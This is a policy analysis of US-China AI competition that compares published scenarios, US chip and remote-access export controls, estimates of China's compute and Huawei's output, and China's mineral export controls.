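OpenAI's four scenarios vary compute and AI adoption, but have no variable for separation. According to DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, both axes of the original diagram measure the American position. The United States leads on both in "America's AI Century". It trails on both in "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics", after relief from export controls, Chinese breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown. In "The US Standard", American data centre construction slows, but customers abroad still prefer American companies because they trust them more. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding compute while more and more countries choose Chinese systems that are cheaper and easier to adapt. This last scenario comes closest to two ecosystems, and it could happen without any new ban.

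In the National Intelligence Council's Competitive Coexistence scenario, the two governments also compete over technology, but they restore trade because both have put economic growth first. Rivalry alone is therefore not enough to produce a split. The scenarios that end in one also include something else, such as a series of crises or a decision to cut the other side off.

### Whether a split would be a failure

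The Council and the World Economic Forum both describe heavy losses from separation. In the Council's *Separate Silos*, consumer prices rise dramatically, and poor countries that cannot join a bloc lose both suppliers and customers. In the Forum's *Geotech Spheres*, inflation reaches double digits and world trade falls below its mid-2020s peak of $33.1 trillion. Some workers gain bargaining power as companies bring jobs home, but inflation cancels most of their wage gains. The Forum extrapolated these figures from its own narratives and existing research, not from an economic model, and it calls the direction of each change illustrative.

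Rhodium Group describes two futures and prefers the more divided one. In that future, called "winning", the coalition has meaningfully reduced its critical dependencies by 2035, and Chinese products no longer enter its sensitive systems. In the other, called "game over", Chinese robots, telecoms equipment and AI services sell across much of the world, and only China comes close to independence.

Anthropic's preferred future looks more like a blockade than a split, because Chinese labs are still short of chips and would use American ones if they could get them. Its neck-and-neck scenario is not a split either, because Chinese models nearly match American ones by using American chips and distilling American models.

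Rhodium Group and the Council disagree partly because the Council also counts the losses of countries that no bloc wants. A protected market that suited Germany and Japan could still leave a poor country with fewer buyers and more expensive equipment, so both accounts could be true of the same world.

They also differ on whether technology would slow down. The National Intelligence Council says that innovation weakens in *Separate Silos* because countries can no longer attract foreign talent or keep up international research. In the Forum's most closed world, adoption is slow because the public loses trust in technology, smaller companies cannot afford it, and many others lack the know-how to automate.

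The Forum's pairing of division with slow adoption is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Forum built slow adoption into Geotech Spheres as one end of a scenario axis. In Tech-based Survival, governments are just as hostile but technology spreads quickly inside each bloc. The world divides into partly connected digital hubs with competing rules, and companies automate to offset the cost of disruption and build duplicate supply chains. Growth continues but is brittle. Of the Forum's four futures, this one most resembles the division that the AI companies and Rhodium Group write about, although the name Geotech Spheres sounds closer to it.

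The Council explains how atrophy would happen, but the mechanism applies unevenly. A small country that loses its foreign researchers and partners may have little left. The United States and China each have a huge home market and enough engineers to run several competing AI labs, and the Council expects large, well-resourced countries to adapt better than most. Its prediction is therefore most convincing for small countries, which have little effect on the race between the two AI industries.

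### War and safety talks

In the Council's scenario, the large militaries avoid direct conflict with one another after the split because they are busy with security at home. Smaller wars break out over scarce resources, or because leaders want to distract the public from domestic trouble, and nuclear weapons spread. In the World Economic Forum's Geotech Spheres scenario, proxy conflicts continue and people fear open war. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American lead in AI to deter aggression.

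Nuclear weapons also spread in Rhodium Group's "game over" scenario, where Chinese goods are everywhere. The United States withdraws from its commitments, leaving Japan, South Korea and Taiwan largely to fend for themselves, and several countries speed up weapons programmes. The Council reaches the same result in a scenario with far less trade. In both accounts, governments want nuclear weapons because they fear a powerful neighbour and cannot rely on an ally to protect them, which suggests that the strength of alliances matters more here than trade. Rhodium Group also considers the risk of serious Chinese pressure on Taiwan, short of war, to be elevated while Donald Trump is president, but it treats this as a risk to watch and does not build either of its scenarios around it.

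The scenarios differ most sharply on safety talks. Anthropic says that productive engagement with China is most likely when the United States is far ahead. It expects a large lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing, and it worries that a close race would tempt both sides to release models without proper precautions. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, instead welcomes the two countries nearing parity, arguing that no global arrangement can work unless both powers accept it.

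Jeffrey Ding adds in ChinAI that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation. This would matter especially if a future agreement relied on on-chip verification, in which features built into chips help inspectors check how owners use them. China would presumably be reluctant to accept such checks on chips it could not buy, or to share the design of its own. Ding accepts that the controls might still be justified.

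Anthropic cites no past negotiation to support its claim, and it explains Washington's side of the bargain much better than Beijing's. A lead provides leverage, but Chinese leaders could also see proposed limits on AI as a way to keep China behind. A country without dangerous models also has less to offer in return for American restraint.

In Rhodium Group's "winning" scenario, Beijing has its own reason to talk. Both countries have models that can attack critical systems on their own, so both are vulnerable, and they begin a dialogue on cyber safety. The coalition secures its own networks first, so it enters the dialogue from a position of strength. This is the more plausible route to talks, but it requires China to have roughly the kind of models that Anthropic wants to keep out of China's reach until 2029 or 2030.

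### Where the 12% comes from

Matsuoka's 12% probability for Geopolitical Bifurcation is a personal judgement. The paper's detailed economic model compares the growth in AI use with the growth in data centre capacity and has no equation for export policy. Matsuoka divided 100 percentage points among five futures and revised the split over five rounds. The other four futures are about who makes money from AI. A crash received 25%, as did a world in which owners of older, paid-off chips undercut newcomers. Demand large enough to fill every data centre received 20%, and a shift of profits towards the software that directs work between models received 18%.

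Matsuoka's estimate for a crash began at 15%, rose to 30% and fell back to 25% after reviewers objected that a few weeks of data did not justify the increase. Matsuoka credits ChatGPT 5.5 with some of that advice and wrote the paper with help from Claude, and discloses in the acknowledgements that the paper assesses the prospects of the companies that own them.

There is also a problem with what the 12% measures. Matsuoka says that bifurcation is better understood as an overlay, since governments could restrict access to AI inside several of the other futures. Yet the five figures add up to 100%, as though only one future could happen, and the paper uses them that way when it averages a new chip company's chances of success. If a split can also occur inside the other futures, its total probability is

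P(split) = 12% + Σ pᵢqᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each other future and qᵢ is the chance of a split within it. Matsuoka names three futures that could contain such restrictions, and they have a combined probability of 68%. If the chance of a split within each were one in five, the total would be about 26%. The one in five is purely an illustration, but any value above zero makes 12% a minimum.

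OpenAI gave no probabilities for its four futures, but a blogger who republished the text added some from a "Chinese perspective". They give 40% to China's AI+ World and 25% to America's AI Century, but explain no method. The blogger's viewpoint is more interesting than the numbers, because it treats the chip shortage as a spur to Chinese industry and does not require China to win the race for the most capable model.

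### Thirteen simulated actors

Researchers have also begun to explore such futures by having language models play governments and companies. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated actor a file of its real counterpart's public actions, such as votes, lobbying and company filings, along with evidence that the other actors cannot see. Each actor first decides what it would do alone. It can then write to a named partner to propose a joint step, stating what it offers, what it needs in return and why the two would do better together.

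One study simulated the US chip controls of October 2022 with agents representing thirteen actors. Acting alone, the agent for the US executive wanted to extend the controls to the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China. The agent for American chipmakers asked instead for graded limits, with legal protection for chips that met them. It offered data on how quickly China could replace American chips and help in lobbying allies. The executive agent agreed. The real government tightened its rules in 2023, so persuasion had moved the agent's position away from what the government actually did.

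None of the 77 coalitions the agents formed joined an American actor to a Chinese one. When the agents were instructed to form coalitions across that divide, 37 of 72 did so. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction and do not present it as a finding about the actors. In a separate run across 15 laws and policies, the agents approached China more often than any other partner, so they were not simply avoiding it.

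The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about how likely cooperation is. The simulation takes the instruction to seek cooperation as given, but in the real world something would have to prompt it, perhaps a new president or a frightening accident. The underlying records are mostly in English and lean towards the United States. They also capture lobbying and lawsuits much better than private negotiation, where a deal between Washington and Beijing would probably begin.

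Role-play did not improve the predictions either. Le and colleagues tested whether the models could tell which groups a policy would help or harm, using a score on which 1 is perfect. Without extra training, a single model that read everything at once scored 0.77. Separate agents scored 0.65, and three rounds of messages raised that only to 0.70. Analysts can make better use of the agents' messages as a list of possible bargains, including what each side would demand in return, and check that list against what the real parties want.

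### Ding's objections to two futures and a short deadline

Replying to Anthropic in ChinAI, Ding argues that the company gives readers a false choice between supporting American leadership and accepting authoritarian AI around the world. In Ding's view, a China that keeps pace in AI would not necessarily spread repression abroad. Many people once expected the internet to bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran, and Ding thinks Anthropic is repeating their mistake in the other direction by assuming that a technology spreads its maker's politics.

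Anthropic's paper uses two scenarios, which it calls hypothetical, to illustrate what policy might change. That purpose does not require a complete list, but the two scenarios do not serve it well. They pair tight controls with a large lead and loose controls with a close race. To judge the controls, a reader also needs to see tight controls with a close race and loose controls with a large lead.

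The race could be close even under tight controls if China learned to make enough good chips. Matsuoka describes a supercomputer in Shenzhen, built from 40,960 Chinese-designed processors with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, that ranked first in the world on the TOP500 list in 2026. It is a few years behind American systems on the measures that matter for AI, but it shows that a fully domestic route exists. The United States could also have a comfortable lead under loose controls. In OpenAI's The US Standard, which comes close to this case, China has the compute but its models still lag.

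Anthropic considers whether Chinese labs could overcome tight controls by finding more efficient methods, and argues that finding them requires experiments, which also need compute. This is a good argument, but it does not apply if China makes its own chips. For that case, Anthropic relies on estimates of a widening gap in compute.

Other authors describe more than two futures. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) describes eight possible worlds. It advises governments to plan for the most likely case and then test each policy against more dangerous ones, according to a summary by UDLAP Observatorio Global. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five futures, including one in which AI stops improving and another in which companies accumulate most of the power. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040,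 publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up, so nobody keeps a commanding lead or needs to race.

Ding's other main objection is to the deadline. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Ding mocks the company for moving the date to 2028. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic writes that it expects such systems to have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with the earlier forecast.

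The stronger part of the objection is that technologies spread slowly after they are invented. Ding found this pattern in more than ten technologies with uses across the whole economy. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding sees the same difficulty in adopting AI in an experiment at OpenAI, where three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up what the AI had produced. China may adopt AI more slowly than most countries, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If Ding is right, Chinese models as good as American ones would not quickly give China the military and economic advantage that Anthropic fears.

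In the best reply to Ding's post, a reader comments that Ding hardly considers the possibility that AI could improve massively in a short time, especially once it helps to build better AI. Rhodium Group reports that leading labs have already begun using their models to develop the next ones. AI can also do some of the work of its own adoption. A factory owner who bought electric motors still had to redesign the factory, but an AI agent can rewrite much of the software around it.

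Some uses of AI hardly need to spread at all. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A single intelligence agency could begin looking for such bugs in other people's systems just as quickly. The history of electricity is a poor guide to a weapon that a single agency can use, even though Ding is not convinced that attackers will gain more than defenders.

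The date matters because it changes the value of chip controls. Ding argues that if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the controls have time to backfire, as China builds its own advanced chip industry and supply chains move beyond the reach of future restrictions. Suppose the controls bring a benefit B if transformative AI arrives and takes effect soon, and a cost C if it does not. With p as the probability that it does, the controls are worth having when

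pB > (1 − p)C

If the cost is a quarter of the benefit, p has to exceed only 20%. Anthropic's case can therefore hold despite considerable doubt about timelines, provided that B is large. The size of B depends on whether tighter controls would produce a lead of one or two years.

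## US export controls and what they do to China's computing power

How long an American lead could last depends partly on how much computing power US export controls keep from Chinese developers. This is hard to judge from the rules alone, because Washington has both tightened and loosened them since 2022 and Chinese companies have found several ways around them.

### From the first controls to the H200

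On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them and computers that contain them to China. It defined the controlled chips by performance, so Nvidia designed slightly weaker ones for the Chinese market. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to many of those chips. In December 2024 BIS also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

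In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the AI chip trade worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers and added a control on the parameters of certain advanced closed models. Middle-tier countries, such as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could each import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s over three years, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it repealed eighteen months later.

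Policy on direct sales to China changed just as abruptly. In April 2025 the administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for Chinese customers, then reversed the decision after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, lobbied Donald Trump in person, according to City Journal, an American policy magazine.

In January 2026 Washington went further and agreed to consider licences for the H200, a much stronger chip, and for comparable products from AMD. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, an exporter may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers. It must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. The Chinese customer must screen its own users so that it does not pass the computing power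 on to anyone Washington has barred.

### The rule of November 2026

None of these rules stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reported that a US agency had begun to map this trade after Moonshot's release of a strong model, Kimi K3, drew attention to it.

BIS closed much of the remote-access gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. US export law governs goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip remotely never receives it, so the rule applies to the supply of the chips. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's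 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that the licence requirement also covers later changes of use. For example, a Malaysian operator that bought its chips to serve local banks would need a licence before taking on a large Chinese customer.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, officials take its speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives about 16,000. The old Diffusion Rule cap of 790,000,000 TPP, which Rhodium Group equates with 50,000 H100s, gives a slightly more exact 15,800. The threshold in chips is then

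12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Reaching it takes far fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, so about 220 of them are enough, or roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

This is a low limit for an industry that trains its leading models on tens of thousands of chips. An exception in the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single recipient 26,900,000 TPP a year, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), or about 1,700 H100s. A Chinese lab might try to stay under the threshold by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites. But training one large model across several sites requires a network that lets them share the work, and the rule adds together data centres linked in this way. The rule is probably weaker against using a finished model to answer users' questions, because that work is easier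 to divide among separate sites.

Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies headquartered in the United States can keep supplying their own data centres in the five countries if they file monthly reports, and that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The second exemption presumably helps ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on such a system.

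The same document repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the tiers and the control on model parameters. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which is the basis for US authority over chips made in Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the bureau. The rule appeared days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. In the same month, Huang resigned from Nvidia in a scandal over ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, calls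 the rule the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term.

Its effects will take a while to appear. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals are open to challenge.

### Controls on models

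In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a different kind of control, requiring licences before any foreigner, even one living in the United States, could use Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreigners from its American users, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a law firm's note reporting that the department also authorised release to specific trusted partners.

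The reason was reportedly computer security. Anthropic had disclosed that a preview of its most advanced model could independently find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

The episode shows that a control on a model works much faster than a control on a chip but is also much cruder. An H100 that reached Shenzhen in 2023 still runs regardless of what Washington decides today, whereas a developer can withdraw a model on its own servers worldwide in an afternoon. Customs officers can stop one crate and let the next one through, but Anthropic could see only accounts, which do not reliably show a user's nationality.

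The control also does not restrict models that other companies publish. A month after the order, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and British and American government testers compared it with leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. A ban on foreign access to American models can therefore deny foreign users only the capabilities that the best open model lacks, and it has to be renewed as that gap changes.

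Chip controls last longer because a rival cannot get a chip factory by downloading files. But both kinds of control give affected countries a reason to stop depending on the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that small and middle powers, including American allies, should negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge. Chinese officials drew a similar conclusion about chips well before June 2026.

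### Where China's compute comes from

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same processing power on paper. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, forecast in October 2026 that China's total would rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. It counted Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, and expected about 65% of the total to come from American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report on the study.

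Rented capacity makes up 1 million of the present figure and 2.8 million of the forecast, or nearly a third. It accounts for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million that China would add, or over 40%. IFP made the forecast before the November rule, so the rented share is a reasonable measure of what the rule puts at risk.

The rented figure is also the hardest to check. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud providers publish nothing about these rentals and, as far as its author knows, do not report them to the US government either. By its count, large American cloud companies hold around 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers have sold since 2022. One million H100-equivalents would be 5% of the world's supply but more than a fifth of China's.

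Smuggling is easier to estimate because physical goods leave traces in customs data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about a third of China's compute at the time. It also found a gap in trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how the chips are smuggled. It found that some restricted chips went to Chinese universities, others passed through Southeast Asia, and one importer that US officials were already examining had brought in $4.6 billion worth.

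Chinese labs can import licensed chips only if both Washington and Beijing allow it. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are only about 1.5 times as good for training as the H200, so a lab with H200s could build a training cluster as capable as an American one by spending 50% more. It found the two nearly equal for many kinds of inference. But Beijing has stopped ByteDance from deploying high-end chips that Washington had cleared, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast, a technology news site. The licences may therefore have added much less computing power in China than the American rule permits.

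The size of the resulting US lead in computing power depends on how it is defined. IFP gives a 16-fold advantage in compute for AI training. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the overall ratio at nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. Rhodium Group compares the computers installed in the United States with all those Chinese companies can use, including ones they rent abroad, and estimates a ratio of about six or seven to one in 2027 under either recent policy or a looser one. Estimates that leave out rented computers make China look weaker than those that count them, so the ratios conflict less than they seem to.

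### Why Huawei cannot make enough chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei would supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had earlier reached nearly the same figure while assuming more chips. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it called very aggressive assumptions, and still found that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls even though Huawei's chip production grows fivefold, because Nvidia makes more and faster chips each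 year.

Even the 2026 figure flatters Chinese industry, since much of the memory in those chips is foreign:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the controls of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), on a smaller Chinese supplier and on smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's 950PR works around the shortage by using slower memory, but that memory suits only the stage of inference in which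 a chip reads the user's prompt, which requires a lot of arithmetic and relatively little movement of data.

CXMT is expanding quickly. It started about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expects 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI breaks the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two factors, how much usable memory each company has and how much compute it pairs with each gigabyte:

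2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The memory gap shrinks rapidly, but the gap in compute per gigabyte more than triples, partly because Huawei's manufacturer SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Without them, SMIC fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly the 5-nanometre level until at least the end of the decade.

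Huawei could make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is about

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of dies of 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 45% of dies of 400. Those are the approximate sizes of the dies in Huawei's 2025 chip, many of which TSMC had made, and in the 950, which relies much more on SMIC. Huawei appears to have accepted a smaller die to get more working chips.

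Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories supplied to it that year. Smuggling that much would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI calls the scenario implausible.

Some published figures are much more favorable to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200 in performance, while Epoch AI puts it at half an H100. Most of the difference seems to come from numerical precision. The 950 performs about as many 4-bit operations per second as the H100 does 8-bit ones, and some models work almost as well with 4-bit numbers.

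The investment research firm Bernstein disagrees more seriously. It expects Chinese suppliers to hold 55% of the home market by 2027 and their capacity to exceed domestic demand by 2028, Forkast reports. The 55% share is compatible with Epoch AI's estimates, since suppliers can dominate a market that is short of chips while making very few by world standards. The surplus conflicts with Epoch AI's model, in which Chinese chip designers compete for scarce memory throughout the period. Epoch AI's forecast is more convincing because it includes the wafer counts and timing behind the shortage. A surplus could still appear if "demand" meant only the chips of Huawei's quality that customers would pay for.

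### Do the controls create the rival they were meant to prevent?

Huang and other critics argue that the controls are self-defeating, because China would have stayed dependent on American chips if Washington had kept allowing their sale. Supporters answer that China was going to build its own chips anyway, and that the controls slow it down and leave it with worse tools.

Compute may matter less than supporters of export controls assume. By IFP's own figures, the United States has 16 times as much training compute as China, but Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. IFP attributes the small gap partly to distillation. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers a broader explanation: controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run, so a country short of chips can still gather enough for one excellent model. AI Futures Project's *Why America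 Wins* makes a similar point about concentration and describes a scenario in which China puts two thirds of its compute into a single national project.

A chip shortage does reduce a lab's other uses of chips, such as running experiments and serving customers. Parrack argues that this will matter more as AI takes over research, because labs with more chips will then be able to run more AI researchers. If so, the controls will have a larger effect in later years than the small gap between models in 2026 suggests. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about AI research that export data cannot confirm.

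The critics' claim about dependence holds only if Chinese customers would have kept buying American chips without the controls. Private companies probably would have. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it, and DeepSeek had to go back to Nvidia after trying to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. But the Chinese government requires domestic chips in state-funded data centres. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government also drafted a plan for a national grid of data centres with 80% Chinese chips by 2028, despite doubts that local factories could supply them. It kept discouraging purchases of American chips after Washington began to offer the H200, so lack of access was not its only reason for turning to domestic ones.

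The controls may still be partly to blame. The United States had spent more than three years showing that it could cut off supplies at short notice, which may be part of why Beijing refused the H200. If so, lifting the controls in 2026 could not undo the effect of imposing them in 2022. The critics may be right about the origin of China's policy but wrong that more sales would now change it. IFP also expects H200 exports to do little to slow the Chinese programme.

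It is unclear whether lost American sales lead to better Chinese chips, but they can improve the chips' software. Each company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips finds faults in Huawei's code, which Huawei can fix for the next customer. Nvidia's software became so good largely through this process. Epoch AI thinks the cycle has barely begun in China but could take hold, helped by labs that publish their methods.

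In hardware, the mechanism is much weaker for now. Huawei's production depends on memory and lithography, which extra orders do not provide. If Nvidia sold another 200,000 H200s in China in 2027, Huawei would probably still sell every chip it could make, so banning those sales would help it little. The controls on chipmaking tools and memory are the main constraint on Huawei, while the controls on finished chips mainly limit how much compute Chinese labs have in the meantime. A critic could consistently oppose one set of controls and support the other, though most public commentators treat them as a single policy.

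Huang's alternative also assumes that Chinese dependence on Nvidia chips would give Washington leverage. For that to work, Washington has to be able to threaten to stop sales, and Beijing has to believe that stopping would hurt. But the more believable the threat, the more reason Beijing has to build a substitute. The leverage is therefore temporary, and Washington would have to use it before Chinese factories caught up. China's own controls on minerals make such threats more dangerous to carry out.

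### The gap in 2027 and in 2030

Rhodium Group's December study is the most useful evidence here because it estimates the compute gap under both policies. In one scenario Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces the new rental rule, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how quickly Chinese factories expand:

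| US compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

If the critics are entirely right, strict controls guarantee rapid growth in Chinese production and looser ones guarantee slow growth. These two cases are the bottom-right and top-left cells of the table, and both are 5. In Rhodium Group's estimates, then, even the strongest version of the backlash would only cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030, and the US lead would have been larger under strict controls in the years before. If the controls affected Chinese production less than that, strict enforcement would leave a wider gap in 2030 too.

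The figures are a much weaker guide to the 2030s. The ratio is the same in the bottom right and the top left, but China's position would be very different. In the bottom right, China would have a large chip industry of its own, and Washington could no longer restrain it by withholding Nvidia chips. In the top left, China would still rent much of its compute from American companies. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei alone makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, more in one year than IFP expects all of China to have at the end of 2027. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but that output could be enough for China to run its economy and armed forces on domestic AI.

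Anthropic and Ding disagree about timing, and the answer determines whether the early or the later years matter more. If AI can soon build its own successors, the side with the most compute at that point could gain a lasting lead, and a 12-fold gap in 2027 would justify facing a stronger competitor in 2035. If such self-improvement is only another step in ordinary progress, as Huang believes, the extra gap gives the US a few years of better products, and the growth of a separate Chinese industry matters more.

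Huawei will be short of memory until about 2028, so strict US controls on finished chips will cause little backlash before then. Once Chinese memory is plentiful, Huawei could fill more orders and would gain more from each customer Nvidia gave up. The case for restricting finished chips is therefore strongest now and weakens over time, while the case for restricting lithography machines lasts as long as China cannot build its own.

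Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely never fully commit to either policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because the people who influence Trump keep changing. It also argues that even a deal with Beijing would first require the United States to stop the smuggling and unregulated rental of chips, since a Chinese company that can get chips through Malaysia has little reason to accept American conditions.

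## China's mineral controls and the logic of retaliation

China has responded to American pressure with controls on minerals four times since 2023. The reported "pause" covers only some of these controls.

China's first round of mineral controls was a response to the US chip controls. From 1 August 2023, Chinese exporters needed a licence to ship gallium or germanium to any country. The rule did not ban exports, but China reported virtually no exports of germanium metal in August and September, according to USGS (2024). Germanium metal exports for January to September were still 34% higher than a year earlier, probably because foreign buyers stocked up before the rule took effect.

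In December 2024, the Biden administration restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and Beijing responded with Announcement No. 46. Its first clause bans exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to US military users or for military purposes. The second clause applies to all American customers. According to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), this clause bars, in principle, sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and requires stricter checks on buyers of graphite.

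The third round, in April 2025, followed Trump's announcement of tariffs on most of the world. Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. In October it added five more rare earths, some processing equipment and some battery materials, and claimed control over foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, and in November China suspended some of its measures for a year as part of a trade truce. In November 2026, it renewed each suspension for about two months.

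| Chinese measure | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium, by licence, for all foreign buyers | In force |
| December 2024, first clause | Dual-use goods for US military users or purposes | In force |
| December 2024, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for any US buyer; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
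| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, by licence | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing equipment, battery materials, foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

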